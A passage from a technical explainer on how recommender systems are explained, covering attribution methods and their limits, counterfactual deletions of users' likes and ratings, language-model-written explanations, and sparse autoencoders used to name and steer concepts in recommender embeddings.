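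attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with feature i, measured at a fraction α of the way along the line. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), and 20 to 300 runs of the model are enough to compute them.

Even with the same baseline, path integration and SHAP can divide a score differently. For example, a model's score might be the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Path integration credits the whole score of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values credit half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

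The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.6 to liking a page that 90% of users like.

| | Baseline: a user with no history | Baseline: the average user |
|---|---|---|
| This user likes the page | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| This user does not like it | 0 | −0.54 |

The like is a substantial reason when compared with a blank history, but it hardly counts when compared with the average user, where a missing like counts heavily. The explanation "because you liked this page" relies on the comparison with a blank history without stating it.

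### The ten best reasons in the toy model

In the toy model with 2,000 independent weak features, the score is the plain sum of the features and each feature averages zero over all viewers. SHAP therefore gives each feature its own value as its attribution, and path integration from zero does the same. Both are exactly right. For a typical viewer who will reply to the post, the contributions look like this:

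| | Number of features | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | about 1,040 | +849 |
| Negative | about 960 | −749 |
| All | 2,000 | +100 |
| The ten largest | 10 | +29 |

The ten largest contributions make up about 3.4% of the positive evidence. They average 2.9 each, of which 0.05 comes from the signal and the rest from chance. For a viewer who will not reply, the ten largest still sum to about 28, so the list of top reasons looks nearly the same whether or not the model predicts a reply. The features on the list also differ almost completely from person to person. Two viewers who will both reply have about a 5% chance of sharing even one feature on their lists.

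The list is arithmetically accurate. Setting those ten features to zero lowers the score from 100 to 71, whereas zeroing ten random features lowers it by 0.5 on average. But the ten are no better as predictors than the other 1,990, and the model's accuracy comes from all 2,000 together, so the list is misleading as an explanation of why the model works.

When Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME, they wrote that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, it isn't reasonable to expect any user to comprehend it, even if the user can inspect every weight. They limit an explanation to K features to make it readable, but the evidence it leaves out still contributed to the prediction.

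A short list may do better for real users, who often have only about a hundred likes. Researchers have to measure how much of a recommendation the list accounts for.

### Testing fidelity by deleting and keeping inputs

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. The standard test deletes the inputs the explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If those inputs mattered, the score should fall. A second test keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains.

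Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, ran both tests on three recommenders: matrix factorisation, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and neural collaborative filtering (NCF). A VAE is a network that compresses a user's history into a short code and rebuilds a full set of preferences from it. NCF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They used film ratings from MovieLens, song ratings from Yahoo! Music, and Pinterest activity, all reduced to whether a user had engaged with an item.

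SPINRec adapts path integration to recommender data. If the path starts from a blank baseline, an item the user never interacted with stays at zero throughout and gets no credit, even though recommenders also learn from what people don't engage with. SPINRec therefore uses the histories of other real users as baselines. It computes one explanation per baseline and keeps the one that scores best on a fidelity test; about ten baselines were enough.

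The table shows how often a user's top recommendation stayed in the top five after the researchers deleted the four items that each method ranked highest. Lower figures mean higher fidelity.

| Method | Films: matrix factorisation | Films: VAE | Films: NCF | Songs: matrix factorisation | Songs: VAE | Songs: NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 91.1% | 68.7% | 63.7% | 45.8% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
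| Path integration from a blank history | 91.6% | 77.0% | 70.5% | 49.2% | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| FIA (estimates each item's influence) | 91.6% | 75.2% | 69.9% | 49.2% | 56.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSHAP (fast approximation of SHAP) | 92.1% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 50.1% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| LIME-RS (LIME for recommenders) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 82.3% | 62.2% | 79.1% | 51.4% |
| Similarity to the recommended item | 94.5% | 90.6% | 76.2% | 58.6% | 67.1% | 63.9% |
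| SHAP4Rec (SHAP on groups of items) | 99.4% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 75.4% | 80.4% | 75.5% |

SPINRec did best in all six columns. But for most users, deleting the four films it ranked highest did not remove the recommendation from the top five. When only two films were deleted, the recommendation stayed in the top five for 97.5%, 90.3% and 86.4% of users, depending on the recommender. Even the best available explanation of two to four items can therefore leave out enough evidence to support the same recommendation.

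A simple rule of thumb, listing the items most similar to the recommendation, beat LIME-RS in five of the six columns and SHAP4Rec in all six, even though it doesn't try to trace how the recommender reached its output. These results reflect the particular versions tested more than the ideas behind them, since DeepSHAP, which also approximates Shapley values, did much better than SHAP4Rec.

The two tests can also give opposite impressions of the same explanation. For matrix factorisation on films, deleting the four films SPINRec chose left 94% of the score, so they seem almost irrelevant. Yet those four alone preserved 88% of it, which makes them seem almost sufficient. Both results are possible because other films in the history can carry the same information. The score may also be high for nearly any history, since even the four films SHAP4Rec chose preserved 68%.

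SPINRec's lead is somewhat overstated because it selects its explanation using the same kind of fidelity test that is then used to evaluate it. Plain path integration, which skips this selection, performs about as well as FIA, and that is probably a fairer measure of the basic method. The recommenders tested are also far smaller than production systems and take only a list of items as input, so the percentages may not carry over to a transformer that reads a thousand past posts.

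Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection to deletion tests. Deleting inputs can produce an example unlike any the model saw in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The objection applies more to the second test, because a history of only four films may be unusual, while a history with four films missing is still quite ordinary. Pandey and colleagues designed their test of attention weights to avoid this problem.

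### What an attribution cannot tell you

A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the score, though people often assume that more of the feature would raise it. Suppose a feature counts how many of an author's posts a viewer opened this week, with a baseline of zero and an actual count of ten. In model A, every opened post adds 0.01 to the score. In model B, the score rises by 0.2 over the first five posts and then falls by 0.1 over the next five, as the viewer tires of the author. The feature's attribution is +0.1 in both models, yet an eleventh post would raise the score in A and, if the decline continues, lower it in B.

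Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. This holds for every attribution method with two properties, including SHAP and path integration. The attributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Someone who sees only a feature's attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether changing that feature would raise or lower the score.

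The theorem's main assumptions are that the feature varies continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as the class of ordinary neural networks. It is a worst-case result. It doesn't apply to linear models such as the toy model, where the attributions are correct, and it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no features such as likes.

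To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and path integration were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. LIME and the plain derivative sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because those models were simple and the questions were about small changes. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

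They recommend testing whether the output reacts to a feature by changing the feature and running the model again. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. Testing the effect of a single like takes only one extra run, with that like removed. The same approach can search for the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the decision.

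*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person can conclude about a model's other predictions from an explanation of one. Before the explanation, the person knows the type of model and one prediction, and many models fit both. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The derivative is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if it is bounded and cannot change too quickly. Adding finitely many more explanations doesn't help.

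The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that the values for one person depend only on the overall average prediction and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can change its predictions everywhere else without affecting the explanation. Two people almost never share the exact value of a continuous feature, but any two share most of their yes-or-no features, so the argument does not carry over directly to a recommender that sees only likes. The standard is also strict, because an explanation has to rule a pattern out with certainty, not just make it unlikely.

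Günther and colleagues still consider such explanations reasonable aids for debugging and exploring data, and suggest supplementing them with facts about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. A company could in principle publish such a limit for its ranking model, though for a large transformer it might be too loose to be useful.

In the toy model, the full attribution is perfect, and the problem comes from shortening it to ten items. The theorems show a separate problem, which is that even a full attribution may give no information about how a model would treat a different input.

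### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order. An engineer who tries a second method will therefore often get a noticeably different list of top features.

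Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which list is correct, because what each method measures depends on its baseline and other settings. They recommend reporting those settings with every attribution and provide a ten-item checklist for doing so. This works well when the methods measure different things, as in the example of the popular page, but it doesn't help with differences between two random runs of LIME. Ordinary users would also have to learn what a baseline is before they could tell what their explanation means.

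Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same method and settings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When two features are correlated, as the like and the follow are, retraining can shift a model's reliance from one to the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each version will change. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the versions or leave the two features unordered.

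The best argument for attribution is that it can expose gross errors. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A short list of features worked well here because a few features largely determined the classifier's output, unlike in the toy model.

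### Explanations written by a language model

A list of weighted features is awkward to read, so some researchers have language models write the explanation as a sentence. One common approach trains the model to imitate customers' reviews. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the results, including "the pool is nice" for a hotel and "it was a good movie" for a film. Such sentences are fluent and may be true, but a review records what a customer thought of the hotel, not why the recommender chose it for this user.

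The usual scores for such text don't detect the problem, because they measure its resemblance to a real review and don't depend on what the recommender computed. Sani and colleagues show that a good paraphrase about watching the sunset from a rooftop bar scores zero on one popular measure, while a sentence with its words scrambled scores 0.94 out of 1 on another.

Their alternative starts from the recommender, which predicts whether a user will like an item from named features, such as a need for a gym and how often reviews of the hotel mention one. SHAP picks out the most influential features, and the language model may write only about those. The explanation is then based on the recommender's computation, but it has the same limits as the SHAP attribution. If the prediction depended on thousands of weak signals, a well-written sentence about three of them would be as misleading as the list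 of ten. The method also needs named features, which the transformer in X's feed doesn't have.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* that one language model can produce several plausible reasons for the same choice, and that not all of them can be the actual reason. When they prompted a model to explain why someone who had visited a garage, fine restaurants and a symphony venue might go to an art museum, its output gave a taste for fine art, cultural experiences or architecture as possible reasons. The output doesn't show which of these, if any, influenced a recommendation.

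One approach makes the explanation part of the recommender. A language model writes reasons why a person might like a place, a second model uses them as one of its inputs to predict ratings, and training rewards the reasons that improve the predictions. On Google Maps data, this reduced the average error in predicted ratings by 3.56% compared with the best competing method, and 566 participants preferred its explanations 61.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the most popular alternative.

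The better predictions show that the text contains useful information, and the participants' preference shows that it sounds convincing. Neither result shows that the text faithfully explains a particular recommendation, because the second model also reads the person's history and may have reached the same prediction without the text. Wang and colleagues report separate evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. To check a single recommendation, an engineer could delete the text, rerun the model and see whether the place keeps its rank.

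## Asking what would have changed the recommendation

You can test whether part of a user's history affected a recommendation by deleting that part and running the recommender again. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose removal would have changed the recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives the example of a user who is recommended *The Godfather II*. If the user had not watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil* instead.

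A counterfactual identifies inputs that would have changed the decision had they been different, while an attribution measures how much each input contributed to a score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that an input can contribute a great deal to the score without affecting the decision. Suppose the top film in a list leads the runner-up by 0.5, and one past viewing added 0.3 to the top film's score and nothing to the runner-up's. That viewing may have the largest attribution, but the film would still have come first without it.

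### Searching for the smallest set

The surest way to find the smallest set of inputs that would have changed a decision is to try removing each input, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until the decision changes. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, did this for a model that predicts gender from the films a person has watched. For one user who had watched 34 films, the smallest set whose removal changed the prediction contained six, and finding it took 117 minutes. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory when it reached the sets of four, of which there are about 21 million.

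A greedy search is much faster. It removes the input that supports the decision most, checks whether the decision has changed, and if not, removes the next one. When the score is a weighted sum, this always finds a smallest set, because no other set of the same size could lower the score by more.

In a nonlinear model, the effect of removing one input can depend on which others have been removed. The search that Ramon and colleagues tested therefore rechecks every remaining input after each removal, but it can still get stuck. Suppose a model recommends a post to anyone who likes a football club's page or follows its account. For a user who does both, removing either one alone has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing either one first.

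With a linear model that predicted gender from Facebook Likes, the search found a set of at most 30 Likes whose removal changed the prediction for 96% of users. With a neural network, it found one for only 70%, partly because the researchers limited the number of steps. Ranking the Likes with LIME and deleting them in order from the top worked for 93%.

Choosing deletions in a good order makes the sets much smaller. For the linear model, the median user needed 3 deletions with the greedy search and 8 with a random one. On data from the dating site Libimseti, the medians were 3 and 29.

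### How many Likes people would have to hide

Chen and colleagues used greedy deletion to find out how hard it would be for people to prevent a prediction about themselves. They used data on 164,883 Facebook users in the United States to build models for 23 traits, following the method of Kosinski and colleagues. For each trait, they assumed that an advertiser would target the 10% of users with the highest scores. Without retraining the model, they then removed each targeted user's Likes, starting with the one that raised the score most, until the user dropped out of that group.

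Users had around 200 to 300 Likes on average, depending on the trait, and had to hide about 7.5 of them. For most traits this was 2% to 4% of a user's Likes. The number depended heavily on the type of model:

| Trait | Logistic regression on 100 components | Logistic regression on Likes | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 9.4 | 65.4 |
| Female | 10.0 | 11.6 | 320.7 |
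| Single | 13.7 | 10.2 | 101.7 |
| **Average of all 23 traits** | **7.5** | **5.5** | **50.6** |

Because naive Bayes double-counts overlapping Likes, someone who hides a few still has dozens of others that support the same prediction. The length of a counterfactual therefore depends on both the model and the person's behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a company could make hiding much harder by switching to such a model, with only a small loss of accuracy.

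Correct predictions were harder to prevent than mistaken ones. With the main model, people who had the trait needed to hide an average of 9.9 Likes, compared with 5.6 for people who didn't have it.

### Short answers from a dense model

The toy model with 2,000 weak features shows how removing seven or eight Likes can reverse a prediction that draws on so many weak signals. For a typical viewer who will reply to a post, positive contributions of 849 and negative ones of −749 leave a total of only 100. Removing 100 points, less than an eighth of the positive evidence, is enough to reverse the prediction.

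The 41 largest contributions sum to about 100, so deleting those 41 features, about 2% of the 2,000, flips the decision. Deleting 41 features at random lowers the score by only about 2 on average. Few deletions are enough because the positive and negative evidence nearly cancel. If every feature contributed exactly 0.05, the total would still be 100, but reducing it to zero would require deleting all 2,000.

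The 41 features decide the outcome for this viewer, although the model would be almost as accurate without them.

Mistaken predictions are easier to flip in the toy model too. When it wrongly predicts a reply, the score averages about 16, and deleting about six features flips the prediction.

This only illustrates the mechanism. Likes are sparse yes-or-no data, so for someone with 200 Likes, a search can remove only 200 inputs. In Chen and colleagues' study, users' scores also had to fall below the top 10%, not below zero.

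### Whether hiding a few Likes lasts

Greedy deletion stops as soon as the decision changes, so the user ends up just below the cutoff. Goethals and colleagues tested what happens as people keep liking pages. Their data had no dates, so they removed a random half of each user's Likes, hid the decisive Likes in the remaining half, and gradually put the removed half back. They targeted users with roughly the top 5% of scores.

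One user, called John, started with 88 Likes and a score of 0.161 as a Republican, above the cutoff of 0.148. Hiding his Likes of "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" lowered the score to 0.140. By the time John had 175 Likes, his score had risen to 0.225 with both pages still hidden, above the new cutoff of 0.194.

John was among the more than 80% of people targeted as Republicans who became targets again. Of the people targeted as men, 57.6% were still not targeted after their Likes had grown by 10%, but only 21.5% after their Likes had doubled. These figures cover people whom the model would have targeted at both times if they had hidden nothing.

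Goethals and colleagues then tried hiding whole categories. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to form 50 groups of pages that people tend to like together. When a counterfactual included a page, they hid every page in its group, including any the user liked later. John's two pages belonged to groups that were clearly about right-wing politics and Christianity, and hiding both groups kept the later score at 0.126. Among the people targeted as men, 86.6% were still safe after their Likes had doubled.

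The improvement makes sense if the Likes share underlying causes. Someone with conservative views will probably like more conservative pages, and these can replace the evidence from the two hidden ones. A group of related pages is closer to the underlying interest, so hiding the group also removes much of the replacement evidence. Lowering the score further at the start, to below the top 10%, helped only for a while because it did nothing about future Likes.

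Hiding more data also weakens predictions that people may want. John would have 149 Likes left, compared with 173 after hiding only the two pages. Goethals and colleagues measured this effect by predicting five personality traits from the remaining Likes. Accuracy fell more when they hid groups than when they hid single pages, and it fell most when the goal was to conceal gender. The losses were small in most cases, but the researchers could not determine how much users would mind them.

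### Longer answers in film recommenders

A recommendation depends on how an item's score compares with the scores of other items, and deleting some of a user's past actions changes all of those scores. ACCENT, a method by Tran and colleagues, therefore ranks past actions by their estimated effect on the score gap between the recommended item and a possible replacement. Removing an action that supports both items equally can't reverse their order.

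In tests on film recommenders, the sets of deletions that change a recommendation are often too long for a person to use. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to push a user's top recommendation out of the top five. The average number of deletions ranged from 10 with ACCENT to 21 with a version of SHAP. Even with ACCENT, only 7% of the successful sets contained fewer than three films.

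Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, looked for the films in a user's history that made one recommendation rank above another. By deleting films from the history, their best method could reverse the order for 80% of users with matrix factorisation and 92% with a variational autoencoder. It deleted an average of 24 and 21 films respectively, nearly a quarter of a user's history. Fewer deletions might be enough, because they were increased in steps of 10% of the history. For some pairs, there may be no set of deletions that reverses the order. The paper gives the example of a recommender trained on a general American audience, which would probably never rank Abbas Kiarostami's *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie*, whatever the user deletes.

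A method's average answer length means little without its success rate, because a method can give shorter answers by failing more often. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods. On film ratings with matrix factorisation, LXR pushed the chosen film out of the top five in 76% of cases, deleting about 11 films. ACCENT deleted about one and succeeded in 15%. Cahlik and colleagues reported a 99% success rate for ACCENT, but with ten deletions and a different recommender.

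Some recommenders compute each prediction from the whole network of users and items, so other people's histories are among the inputs. For one such recommender, the most successful method in the comparison changed about 221,000 links in a data set of 575,000, which is far too many to use as an explanation. The number is partly a result of the method, which starts with a very large set and shrinks it, so the recommendation may not have depended on so many links. But a method that changed about one link succeeded only 13% of the time.

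Cahlik and colleagues tried to make long sets of deleted films readable by having language models summarise them in phrases such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". In the best case, the summaries fitted an average of 52% of the deleted films. They fitted the deleted films at most 22 percentage points more often than the user's other films, and one summary, about comedies from the 1980s and 1990s, fitted the other films better. These summaries seem to describe a person's general taste at least as much as the reason for one recommendation. A more direct test would be to delete every film that fits the summary and see whether the recommendation changes.

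### What a counterfactual answers

A counterfactual shows exactly whether the system would have made a different decision without certain inputs, and anyone who can rerun the system can check the answer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call this a causal explanation in a narrow sense, because it covers causes inside the system but not outside it. For example, if deleting someone's Like of "Curly Fries" stops a model from predicting that they are highly intelligent, the Like caused the prediction, but this doesn't explain why intelligent people liked the page.

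The question can also have several correct answers. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad and at a casino, and it would have let the payment through if either fact had been missing. Each fact is then a complete explanation. In the toy model, removing the 41 largest contributions flips the decision, but so does removing only the next 53. The model has enough positive evidence for up to eight such sets with no features in common. A company that shows a user only one set could therefore pick the one that sounds most innocent.

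"Removal" can mean deleting actions only from the input of a finished model, as Chen and colleagues did with Likes, or deleting them from the training data as well. ACCENT estimates the effect of the second kind, which matters because a recommender may have learned a user's embedding from those actions. Its estimates are harder to check because a proper test requires retraining. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) found that the greedy version of ACCENT produced smaller sets but could be wrong more often.

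For a feed like X's, even a check without retraining would have to cover more than the ranking model. Deleting a like also affects the search for posts by strangers, so a new candidate may take first place even if the old candidates' scores keep their order.

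## Finding nameable concepts inside recommender models

Deleting past actions and rerunning a recommender can show which actions changed a recommendation, but not how the model represented them. That information is in the embeddings, but their coordinates usually have no fixed meaning. The sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier rewrites each embedding as a few active units, in the hope that people can name each unit ("horror films", say). Researchers had already used this method on language models, and several groups applied it to recommenders in 2025 and 2026.

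### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes in an embedding x and computes a number, called an activation, for each unit in its hidden layer. This layer is usually several times as wide as the embedding. The autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the embedding from what is left:

a = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b) + c))

x̂ = Va + b

W, V, b and c are learned parameters, and ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of V is the direction that belongs to one unit. The rebuilt embedding x̂ is therefore b plus the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

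loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt embedding, and the second penalizes large activations. A simpler version has no TopK step and uses a larger λ to push most activations to zero.

The earlier example of five interests in a two-dimensional embedding can serve as a tiny autoencoder with one unit per interest if W and V both contain the five directions, b and c are zero, and K is 1.

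| Unit | Direction | Football fan, embedding (0.90, 0.30) | Fan of football and gardening, embedding (0.19, 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Cooking | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gardening | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.55 | 0.19 |
| Chess | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Jazz | (0.31, −0.95) | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| **Active unit** | | Football | Cooking |
| **Rebuilt embedding** | | (0.90, 0) | (0.19, 0.59) |
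| **Squared error** | | 0.09 | 0 |

The reconstruction of the football fan's embedding loses the second coordinate. The other embedding is reconstructed perfectly, but from the cooking unit, even though this person has no interest in cooking. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no labels, so a low loss does not show that the units match people's real interests.

### Naming units and changing them

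To name a unit, researchers look at the items or users that activate it most strongly. They compare these with known genres or tags, or ask a language model what they have in common. The resulting name describes a correlation, so to test whether the unit affects recommendations, researchers change its activation, rebuild the embedding and run the rest of the recommender on it. They call this steering.

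Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to small transformers trained on film ratings and music listening histories. In the main film experiment, each embedding had 64 numbers and the autoencoder had 2,048 units. For each of 19 genre labels, they found the unit whose activation correlated best with the label. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.32 for drama and 0.29 for crime. The average across genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single coordinates of the original embeddings. Other units matched non-genre categories, such as films from the 1980s or films not in English.

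The researchers could also steer recommendations by changing a unit's activation. When they set the science-fiction unit to 5, higher than most values in the data, one user's list filled up with science fiction. Many of these films were also action films or thrillers, which had dominated the user's original list. Across all users, a genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily with the activation of its unit. Accuracy mostly fell by less than 10% while the activation stayed between −2 and 2, but could fall much further when the activation exceeded 5.

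For comparison, Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a classifier on the genre labels to find the best direction for each genre. These directions had an average correlation of 0.7 with the genres, so the embeddings contain more information about genre than any single unit captures. But the units worked about as well as these directions for steering.

In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) added autoencoders to two recommenders, the linear model ELSA and the variational autoencoder MultVAE, which both compress a user's history into one embedding. They named the 8,192 units using tags that MovieLens users had written. Tags such as "james bond" and "quentin tarantino" activated a small, distinctive set of units, while "boring" activated many. For one ELSA user who had mostly watched classic Hollywood films and musicals, boosting the "love story" unit added *Titanic* to the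 recommendations, but also *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*, so the new list still reflected the user's taste.

Steering MultVAE worked poorly, although its units were the most selective for tags by one of the two measures used. Boosting the unit that best represented a tag did not move the recommendations towards that tag, because many tags shared the same unit. Choosing the unit most unique to each tag helped only partly. A unit with a convincing name is therefore not necessarily useful for controlling recommendations.

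### What the rebuilt embedding leaves out

The units describe the rebuilt embedding, which differs slightly from the one the recommender uses. Klenitskiy and colleagues measured the difference by putting the rebuilt embeddings into the film recommender. The table gives accuracy as nDCG, which is higher when the film a user watched next appears nearer the top of the list.

| Average number of active units | Variance explained | Accuracy (nDCG) | Share of the catalogue recommended |
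|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | | 0.100 | 21.7% |
| 102 | 96% | 0.098 | 21.0% |
| 29 | 85% | 0.095 | 19.0% |
| 9 | 68% | 0.087 | 16.1% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.058 | 11.4% |

The researchers used the setting with 102 active units for their other experiments. It preserves the recommendations well, but it uses 102 activations to describe an embedding of 64 numbers, which is too many for a short explanation. With nine active units, few enough for a person to read, accuracy falls by 13% and catalogue coverage by 26%.

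The larger fall in the second figure suggests that the part left out contains a good deal of information about less common tastes. That would make sense, because a penalty on activations removes small activations first. However, none of these studies directly examined that part.

The loss in nDCG varied among other recommenders. With ELSA embeddings of 1,024 numbers, Spišák and colleagues kept 87% of the nDCG with 8 active units and 94% with 32. Training the autoencoder to match the direction of the embedding, rather than its exact position, raised the 94% to 97%. MultVAE lost more nDCG than ELSA. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) lost almost none on film data, where nDCG fell from 0.1204 to 0.1202, but they kept between 36 and 56 active units for embeddings of only 64 numbers.

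A small remainder can account for much of a single recommendation's score. If a recommender scores items with a dot product, the score is exactly the sum of contributions from each active unit, the remainder, and b (which is zero here). Suppose the football fan in the example gets a post with the vector (0.5, 1). The football unit contributes 0.45 to the score and the remainder contributes 0.30, for a total of 0.75. The remainder is only 10% of the embedding's squared length, but it accounts for 40% of this score.

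Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, tackled this problem by training the autoencoder to preserve scores as well as embeddings. Apart from penalties that keep most units inactive, their loss is

loss = α‖x − x̂‖² + β × average of (s − ŝ)²

where s is the recommender's original score for a user and an item, and ŝ is its score for the rebuilt embeddings. The recommender itself stays fixed. Without the second term, the top 30 recommendations matched the original ones poorly. A larger β improved the match, but the gains tapered off while more units became active. The units were most coherent at intermediate values, so the designer has to trade some fidelity for readability.

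### One concept in many units

Splitting happens when several units divide a concept between them. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a unit for the *Star Wars* films in general and separate units for *Episode I* and *Episode IV*. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, but switching off only one of these units may leave most of the concept in place.

Kozaczuk and colleagues generated artificial purchase histories from 75 known interests, so they could measure how their autoencoder split single interests across several of its 300 units. The median correlation between a unit and its best-matching interest was about 0.35, and it rose to about 0.70 after they merged units with similar directions.

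Absorption happens when a general unit stays off because a more specific one already covers the case. Suppose one unit represents animation and another, with a perpendicular direction, represents Japanese films. A Japanese animated film could activate both units at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between them would rebuild the same embedding with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training may therefore produce a unit for anime and leave the animation unit off for those films. An engineer who used the animation unit to find animation viewers would miss the anime fans.

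Researchers designed nested autoencoders, also called Matryoshka autoencoders, to reduce both problems. The first few units have to rebuild the embedding on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do so, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

loss = Σ αₘ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

where x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the embedding rebuilt from the first m units alone. The early units have to stay general, because later ones cannot take over part of their work.

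Alfasi and colleagues trained a nested autoencoder on their 20-number embeddings of Amazon fashion products. It had 50 units in overlapping groups: the first 5, the first 10, the first 15 and so on. A language model gave the first 22 units broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" and gave most of the last 14 narrower ones, including particular kinds of women's clothing. The broad concepts are meant to come first, as they did here, but that broad label is almost uninformative in a catalogue of fashion products.

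They then multiplied the activations of six units with labels related to women's products by 1.5 or by 0.5, and tested this on 50 users with 50 recommendations each. Women's products made up 53% of the original recommendations, 54% after the increase and 52% after the decrease. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but each is only half a product per list. Larger multipliers moved the share further. The study did not change six random units for comparison, so this is fairly weak evidence that these six encode gender in particular. It also compares the nested autoencoder's accuracy only with that of an ordinary autoencoder, not with that of the original embeddings, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost in rebuilding the embeddings.

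Research on popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular, includes better controls. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) made two versions of users' histories, one with every item replaced by a random popular item and one with every item replaced by a random unpopular item. They measured how much each unit's activation differed between the two versions, then lowered the activations of units that responded to popular items and raised those of the others, starting with the units that showed the largest difference. The Gini index in the table would be 0 if the system recommended all films equally often.

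| Units adjusted, out of 4,096 | Gini index | Accuracy (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.749 | 0.117 |
| 1,024 | 0.747 | 0.117 |
| 2,048 | 0.732 | 0.117 |
| 3,072 | 0.702 | 0.114 |
| 4,096 | 0.668 | 0.111 |

Adjusting the quarter of the units most closely tied to popularity brought almost no improvement, and results kept improving until the researchers had adjusted every unit. Popularity therefore seems to be spread across the whole representation. On music data, though, adjusting the first 1,024 units produced nearly two thirds of the total gain. In the 2026 paper, which used a different autoencoder and a different adjustment, lowering just a few units had a sharp effect on the film data. The data and the method both seem to affect how concentrated popularity is.

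The 2026 paper also applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen units, which matters because almost any disturbance might make recommendations more varied. With the identified units, 56.5% of films appeared in users' lists at least five times, compared with 47.9% for random units. The gap was similar in relative terms for beers (29.4% and 24.1%) but small for businesses on Yelp (35.9% and 34.0%). With the strictest rule for choosing units, random ones did slightly better on Yelp.

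### How well the names hold up

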